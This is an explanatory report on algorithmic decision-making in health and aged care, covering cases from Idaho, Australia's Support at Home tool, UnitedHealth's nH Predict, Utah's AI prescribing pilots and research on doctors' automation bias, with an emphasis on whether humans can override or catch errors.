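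In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the participants, wrote that the lawyers found the formula was derived from historical records after the state had discarded about two-thirds of them because of data-entry errors and nonsensical entries. The formula's weights were therefore based on records that might not represent the people whose budgets it set.

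In March 2016 the federal court ruled that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The court gave the state 90 days to propose four plans for repairing the programme, including one to fix the budget tool, according to the ACLU's *Questions and Answers about the Idaho adult DD class action lawsuit*. The participants had also asked for better notices and a working appeal system.

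A settlement later in 2016 required a new system, designed with input from participants and their families. Eight years later, Idaho still had not introduced one that the ACLU considered fair, and the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps enforce an order, to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* gives this history from the plaintiffs' side. The original injunction had restored services to their earlier level, which mattered because the wait was so long.

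### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australia adopted a similar arrangement nationally on 1 November 2025, when it launched Support at Home, which pays for help such as nursing, cleaning and personal care. An assessor enters information about an older person into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and an algorithm assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs the funding.

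The funding algorithm has three layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well existing help meets their needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated than that of similar people. Government rules set out the criteria for the first two layers but omit the equations for the third, according to an official's email in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

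Assessors are not allowed to override the level of ongoing home support, although the software lets them do so. Its override function asks for a reason, but the department's instructions limit its use to a few other outcomes, such as short-term restorative care, end-of-life care and residential care. An assessor who believes that a level 3 client needs level 4 must accept level 3. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor use of the function and follow up on overrides that broke the guidance.

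At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not change the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the government had decided to remove the override in the run-up to its 2024–25 budget. The department answered that assessors use clinical judgement when they fill in the tool, and that people with similar needs should get the same funding.

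#### How well the department tested it

The department says it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial. It hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data. The consultants judged the data mainly for use in a system that would run alongside funding decisions, with a person making the final decision. They advised that a classification system should run for a period without affecting anyone's funding. They did not examine whether the department's system was good enough to remove the human decision-maker.

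They also found that fewer than 3% of the people in the trial completed the questionnaires on incontinence or depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors seldom used the tests of memory and thinking during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. A large total can therefore hide how little evidence there is about the problems that make someone hard to care for.

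More than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm before it became binding. But the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials acknowledged they had not consulted anyone outside on the final algorithm.

#### Reviews and the campaign for an override

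Clients have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a classification. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that clients made 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them. It confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or about 59% of those it decided on their merits. Clients withdrew 215 requests, and the department rejected 102 as having no legal standing.

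That 59% doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a strong case, some clients with poor results never ask, and the withdrawals leave many disputes unresolved. Still, reviewers found reason to change a substantial number of decisions that the assessor could not have changed.

In mid-2026, the government gave people with motor neurone disease a faster route, after the tool repeatedly failed to capture how quickly they were deteriorating, and let assessors escalate complex cases in which the result did not seem to fit. Assessors could then change the information in the system, but the algorithm still set the funding. The Senate went further and passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party voted against it. Egan reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight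 of home care algorithm* (2026) that the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, responded by promising a new form of human oversight.

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the report, which calls the tool a "technological black box" unless the department becomes more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box. Both descriptions are partly true, because the algorithm is a set of rules and equations that experts could read, but the public lacked the information needed to reproduce a result. The department published more about the algorithm on 6 October,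 but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether that was enough.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials who sign off assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. The investigation did not test whether the classifications were medically correct, so it does not estimate how many people are on the wrong level.

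In late November, a parliamentary committee also said clinicians should be able to override the algorithm (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026). Yesil pointed out in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) that an override would leave the faulty scoring in place. As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot change a home-support level. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

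### Predicted stays in private Medicare plans

The prediction that ended Frances Walter's nursing-home coverage came from nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary NaviHealth built from the records of about six million patients. STAT found that by 2023 the company wanted case managers to keep total stays within 1% of the predictions.

In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The complaint alleges that the company used an algorithm in place of doctors' judgement and continued because it knew few patients would appeal.

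UnitedHealth denies this and has said the lawsuit has no merit. It has said that nH Predict is a guide to the help a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, and that the company applies Medicare's coverage criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The complaint alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Critics often call the 90% figure the algorithm's error rate, but it covers only the denials that patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would remain untested and could include many mistakes or few. If the allegation is true, the company has good reason to check the denials that nobody appealed.

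Figures for all private Medicare plans show a similar pattern, though with a much higher appeal rate. Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry, notes that the plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. The figures cover many kinds of treatment, so they cannot confirm the complaint's numbers for nursing-home care.

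In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims that the company had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. These claims rely on plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court therefore has to decide whether people made the decisions as the company had promised, not whether each patient needed more care.

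The case was still ongoing in late September 2026, and the court had required UnitedHealth to hand over internal information. The central allegations remain unproven. Humana, which also used NaviHealth, faces a similar class action. Cigna is defending a separate case over a system that let its doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second, according to the complaint. If so, a doctor's signature on a denial is very weak evidence that the doctor considered the patient.

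### Prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treatment. Potter puts the number at fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in the private plans. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the program, began testing a wider approval requirement through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and the agency plans to run it through 2031.

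The pilot applies to treatments that the agency considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. It excludes emergency care. Technology companies use AI to compare requests with Medicare's coverage rules. The software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one.

The doctor who examined the patient cannot overrule that clinician. The doctor can send more evidence, resubmit the request as many times as necessary and ask to discuss it with a reviewer. The doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

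Critics object mainly that the companies gain from refusals, because they receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. A low refusal rate would not answer this objection, because doctors may stop proposing a treatment once they expect a dispute. Spending would fall whether those treatments were wasteful or necessary. To find out which they were, researchers would have to follow patients who did not get the treatment, including those whose doctors never requested it.

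### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

An algorithm can also treat people unfairly when a doctor has a real chance to correct it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed this for a commercial score that a large US teaching hospital used to choose patients for a programme offering extra nursing support and easier access to appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

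The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Near the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their blood pressure and diabetes were also less well controlled.

Although the algorithm did not use race as an input, it was biased because its designers had built it to predict the cost of a patient's care over the coming year. Cost was a misleading stand-in for illness. Sick people generally need more treatment, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

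Suppose two patients are equally ill, and full treatment would cost $10,000 a year for each. One gets all the treatment he needs and the other gets 80% of it, so an accurate model predicts costs of $10,000 and $8,000. If the programme uses predicted cost to measure need and enrols everyone above $9,000, it takes only the first patient. The second would reach the threshold only if he were sick enough to need $11,250 of treatment a year.

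To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection at the 97th percentile. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors corrected only a small part of this bias when they decided whom to enrol. One likely reason is that a primary care doctor sees only her own patients, not the whole ranking. She may notice that one patient is sicker than the score suggests, but she cannot see that this is also true of Black patients across the hospital.

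Changing what the algorithm predicted worked much better. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tested a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. The test used only records, so it does not show how many hospitals later used a corrected score or whether their patients became healthier.

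In October 2019, New York's insurance and health departments told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. A 2024 federal rule gave hospitals and insurers that receive federal money until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

### Could the person who met the patient change the result?

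| Case | Person who met the patient | What that person could change |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, from 2016 | Nurse | The answers, but not the hours |
| Idaho | Assessor | The answers, but not the budget, although the participant could appeal |
| Australia | Assessor | The answers, but not the level of ongoing home support |
| nH Predict | Treating staff | The medical evidence, while the insurer decided when to stop paying |
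| WISeR | Treating doctor | The evidence and the number of attempts, but not the decision |
| Care programme | Primary care doctor | Whether to put forward a patient whom the score had flagged |

Only the primary care doctor had much say over the outcome, and in that case human judgement did little to correct the main fault. An override helps when an assessor can see something unusual about one patient, such as an amputation that the questionnaire misses or a disease that is advancing quickly. It does little to correct a bias or coding error that affects thousands of people slightly, because each case may look plausible by itself. Someone with access to all the results has to look for such errors.

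Assessors who cannot override the formula can still influence its result through the answers they record. A nurse who knows that "needs some help" leads to too few hours of care may write "needs full help" instead. That may be the kindest thing to do for the patient, but it gives an advantage to people whose assessors know how the formula works. It also makes the records inaccurate, so if the state later uses them to update the formula, the new version will reflect answers that assessors adjusted to get around the old one.

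An open override would leave a better record. Australia's software already prompts assessors for a reason whenever they depart from a result. If assessors could override home-support levels, the department could count how often they did so, compare assessment organisations and see whether the overrides clustered around particular illnesses. Frequent overrides for motor neurone disease would have pointed to the problem without a political campaign. The department could also identify assessors who overrode too freely, which would address the concern about consistency that led it to remove the power.

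## AI systems that prescribe under medical review

In Utah's AI prescribing pilots, a doctor must at first approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, whereas assessors in Australia's aged-care system cannot change the algorithm's result. If the pilots produce good results, doctors will later check only a sample of prescriptions that have already gone out.

The pilots run in a regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement in which a state suspends certain rules for a supervised trial of a new service. Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, signed the first prescribing agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions for Utah patients in January 2026. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce calls the programme the country's first with state approval in which an AI can legally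 take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the sandbox, lists three later pilots by other companies in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Legion Health and August AI pilots cover renewals, and in the Nolla Health pilot an AI starts new treatment.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title, sets out the steps. A patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside service. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. Doctronic also looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If Surescripts lists a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor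 takes over.

Next, the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any lab tests that the patient should have had.

The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it prepares one for 30, 60 or 90 days and labels it for the pharmacist as coming from an AI. It passes complicated cases and those with conflicting information to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor.

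A reporter who tried the service for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) asked for a normally eligible drug. The reporter had recently refilled the prescription, and the system refused the request and transferred them to a video call with a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Some, such as vitamin E, carry little risk, while others can cause serious bleeding. The list excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. The state later removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, leaving 190. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

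### From full review to sampling

The signed agreement describes three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

The AI's output is advisory in the first phase. From the second phase on, the pharmacy can supply the drug based on that output unless the pharmacist or patient asks for a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to review every decision.

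Published accounts also differ on what the number 250 refers to. In the agreement, it refers to patients, whatever drugs they take, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the rule the same way. But Axios, citing Politico, reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

The state has since adopted a rule close to the one Axios described. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of drugs now leaves the first phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions from that group and the state has approved the move.

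Counting by group is safer, because the first 250 patients might include only a handful who take blood thinners. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors must review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves on. However, one class combines aspirin with two powerful blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, so it could reach 250 prescriptions mostly through aspirin.

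About seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The agreement's initial term ended in October 2026. Any continuation requires a new decision by the office, according to the state's page, which contains no announcement of one.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the sheet's percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The table applies the percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

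| Result | Share | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of recommended renewals | 698 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with passing it on | 69% of those requests | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 31% of those requests | 87 |

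The first doctor therefore agreed with the AI in 848 of the 1,000 cases, or about 85%. The 91% figure leaves out the requests that the AI did not recommend renewing. In most of the disagreements, the AI was too cautious, which may delay a patient's treatment but is less dangerous than a wrong approval. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

The 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. When the first doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. This second review could only raise the agreement rate. Neither report mentions a second review of the renewals that the first doctor approved, which is where any missed errors would be.

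Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about an important symptom, the doctor might approve the renewal, as the AI had, without knowing about it.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible because no system can match every doctor when doctors disagree. But agreement doesn't establish that a decision was correct, since two doctors can make the same mistake. The state has started an independent evaluation, which did not contribute to the May figures.

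Less is known about what happened to patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

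The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. At the launch, the state had promised to track whether patients got their refills on time and kept taking their medicines. These results matter most for the pilot's purpose, but the office postponed most of them to later phases.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Unlike Doctronic's AI, which continues treatment that a clinician has already chosen, Nolla's AI chooses the initial treatment itself. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported the approval on 5 October 2026, the day the service started.

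Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI analyses the images, recommends a treatment and checks on the patient every week. A clinician takes over if the treatment is not working.

The state limited the pilot to adults with mild to moderate acne and to topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The AI cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Software rules also block or escalate cases where the patient is pregnant, is breastfeeding or has severe acne.

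The review again has three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, doctors review each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. The state requires approval from two independent doctors.
- For about the next 500 patients, doctors review prescriptions afterwards, once a week.
- After that, doctors check at least 10% of cases each month, along with every report of harm.

Nolla was at the first stage in October 2026. To move to the next stage, it must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and the AI must not have missed any patient whom the rules should have stopped. According to the state page, this evidence must come from "hundreds of cases", which suggests that 100 patients may be too few.

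The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to share anonymised data with state-vetted outside auditors. If the AI causes serious harm, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review.

Acne is a relatively low-risk condition to start with. A wrong cream may irritate the skin or do nothing, but the patient can stop using it, and a weekly check-in should reveal the problem quickly. Good results with acne would therefore be weak evidence that an AI could safely start patients on heart drugs.

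### What a record without errors can prove

Suppose doctors review n prescriptions and find no serious errors. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

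p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the numbers in the two pilots.

| Cases without a serious error | True rate could be as high as | Errors per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 | One drug group in Doctronic's first phase |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 | Nolla's second stage |
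| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | Doctronic's second phase |

The true rate may be far lower, but the cases alone cannot show that. A 1.2% limit might be acceptable for an acne cream, but for a blood thinner it would allow 120 dangerous prescriptions per 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers would notice every serious error and that the patients they review resemble those who come later. If one patient in 500 has a condition that makes a renewal dangerous, the chance that none of the first 250 has it is 0.998²⁵⁰, or about 61%. Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Such tests can deliberately include rare conditions, but they cannot show whether real patients will take usable photographs or mention a pregnancy.

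Changes to the software weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals, because reviewers had found many of its refusals too cautious. A system that approves more borderline cases will probably make more mistakes on them, so its record from before the change would be a poor guide to its safety.

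Sampling can miss problems too. Suppose Doctronic renews 2,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are seriously wrong. If doctors check a random 10%, they have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. If they check 5%, the chance rises to about 60%. Complaints and pharmacists' questions may reveal some of the errors the sample misses.

Agreement targets are also hard to verify with few cases. If doctors agree with an AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set higher targets for Legion's psychiatric renewals, above 98% at first and above 99% later. Even if the tool meets these targets, a single dangerous approval could matter more than dozens of harmless disagreements. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine doctors, told the state's medical board that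 agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use without prior review by a doctor.

### The medical board's call for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing, called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

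The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They saw no reason to suspend the pilot while a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They also invited the board to examine the results and advise on future proposals.

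The reply answers the concern about patients in the first phase, but the board also objected to renewals without a doctor, which are the purpose of the later phases. Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the board, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect told members they had no say (*The Vindicator*'s "Is AI the right prescription?" (2026)).

Relations have improved since then. The state and the board set up a joint working group, and board members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

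#### The dispute over health records

Part of the disagreement is about what the AI can know. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full health record may also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings and notes from a recent hospital stay. On 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered three ways to deal with this gap:

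- Require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or hold a free video appointment before the AI could renew anything.
- Require Doctronic to recommend these steps on the patient's first or second visit, but let the patient decline and record the reason.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended the second option. Its main argument was that doctors and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions with limited information. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. A strict rule could also exclude people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

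The comparison has limits, and the office acknowledged some of them. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing information also matters most in long-term illness, which most of Doctronic's drugs treat.

The office's other main argument is weaker. It said the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine lab tests. But the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the memorandum itself describes kidney tests as relevant to people who take it.

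The memorandum proposes extra checks for several other drugs on the list. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask patients about signs of bleeding and pass any worrying answer to a doctor. These patients would need current lab results on file, start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor after about 90 days. People taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

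These checks would address part of the board's objection by bringing a doctor back at set intervals for some of the riskiest drugs. They would also reduce the time the AI saves.

### Open questions in federal law

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that directly affects medical decisions. States regulate the practice of medicine, and Doctronic's executives say their AI falls under that. Some experts think it now falls under the FDA's authority. The executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

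Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided they can review the basis for its advice. Doctronic would have a harder time claiming that exemption in the second phase, when a prescription can reach the pharmacy before any doctor has seen the case. The state says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, which leaves the agency to decide whether the system is a medical device.

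State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah addresses this by issuing every prescription under the name and licence of a doctor, who either approves it directly or sets the protocol that the AI follows. It is unclear whether approving a protocol in advance satisfies federal law when the doctor has not considered the individual patient, or who would be liable for a mistake.

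### Consultations led by AI and approved later

Akido Labs uses ScopeAI, an AI system it developed, to run whole consultations at its clinics in southern California, according to a September 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*. A medical assistant with limited clinical training sits with the patient and asks the questions that ScopeAI generates. The system analyses the answers, suggests further questions, and then produces a list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. A doctor later approves or corrects the plan.

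This arrangement lets assistants spend more time with patients while each doctor handles more cases. But the doctor has to judge a plan for someone they may not have met, using answers to questions the AI chose. An experienced clinician in the room might notice that the patient is short of breath, or ask about something the system left out.

Akido said that, in tests, the correct diagnosis was among ScopeAI's top three at least 92% of the time. The doctor would have to look beyond those three in up to 8% of cases. The 92% figure comes from the company and does not measure whether patients recovered.

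Synyi AI, a company based in Shanghai, began a trial at a clinic in eastern Saudi Arabia in April 2025. Patients described their symptoms to an AI on a tablet, and human assistants helped collect images and other data. The AI then proposed a treatment plan for a doctor to approve. The trial initially covered about 30 illnesses, including asthma and sore throats, according to a Bloomberg report from May 2025.

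Synyi said its system made errors in fewer than 0.3% of cases in earlier tests. By the rule of three, the clinic would need about 1,000 consecutive consultations without an error to support that figure in practice. When Bloomberg reported on the clinic, only dozens of patients had used the service.

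## Whether staff catch errors and keep their skills

Utah's prescribing pilots rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, as the Shanghai insulin trial did. How well this protects patients depends on how many wrong decisions the doctors correct and how many good ones they undo.

### What review has to achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI makes 1,000 treatment decisions and 30 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so they correct 18 and the other 12 reach patients. They also wrongly reverse 5% of the 970 sound decisions, or about 48. About 60 patients therefore get a wrong decision, compared with 30 if there had been no review.

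Review could still be worthwhile, because some mistakes are much worse than others. A missed error might cause a serious bleed, while a wrong reversal might only mean an extra appointment. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, f the share of sound decisions that they reverse, and h the harm of an AI error divided by the harm of a wrong reversal. Review does more good than harm if

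h · c · e > f · (1 − e).

In the example, reviewers undo about 2.7 sound decisions for every error they correct, so h has to be above 2.7. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Situation | Errors corrected | Sound decisions undone | Wrong decisions before review | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 48 | 30 | 60 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of errors | 27 | 48 | 30 | 51 |
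| Reviewers reverse only 1% of sound decisions | 18 | 10 | 30 | 22 |
| The AI makes 100 errors | 60 | 45 | 100 | 85 |

Reviewers who catch 90% of an AI's errors but reverse 5% of its sound decisions add more errors than they correct when the AI is wrong less than about 5.3% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, these reviewers help only when the AI's error rate is higher than that. Review also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more sound decisions to undo.

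To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, researchers need cases in which they already know the AI's advice is wrong. Agreement rates like those from Utah don't measure this, because a reviewer who approved all 1,000 decisions would have a 100% agreement rate without catching any errors.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In mid-2025, researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned 44 doctors to two groups and asked them to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and checking their output. Both groups could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for each case, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to one group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic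 reasoning, while the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Reading a wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect than that. Half of the flawed group's recommendations contained no planted error, and only about 70% of doctors consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial does not show how much worse doctors do with wrong AI advice than with no AI, because both groups had AI. Part of the 14-point gap therefore reflects good advice that one group missed. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's notice for a talk on the research, wrongly describes the gap as a drop relative to doctors working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports a simulation that provides the missing comparison, in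 which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they had been at baseline.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that a language model made by itself. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

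That is a clear net gain, but doctors were much less likely to resist wrong advice when they thought the citations supported it. In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for CORA's.

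Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists had a smaller drop, from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would be likely to tolerate, and radiologists who used such a product in their ordinary work might learn to distrust it.

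*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examines 560 estimates that pathologists made, with AI advice, of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. In 38 of them, or about 7%, wrong advice led a pathologist to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25. In 29 others, correct advice led a pathologist to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the advice was good, so it is not comparable with the mammogram figures.

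Some of this deference has little to do with whether the adviser is a machine. In an earlier experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written entirely by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that inaccurate advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. Replacing an AI adviser with a human would therefore not remove the problem.

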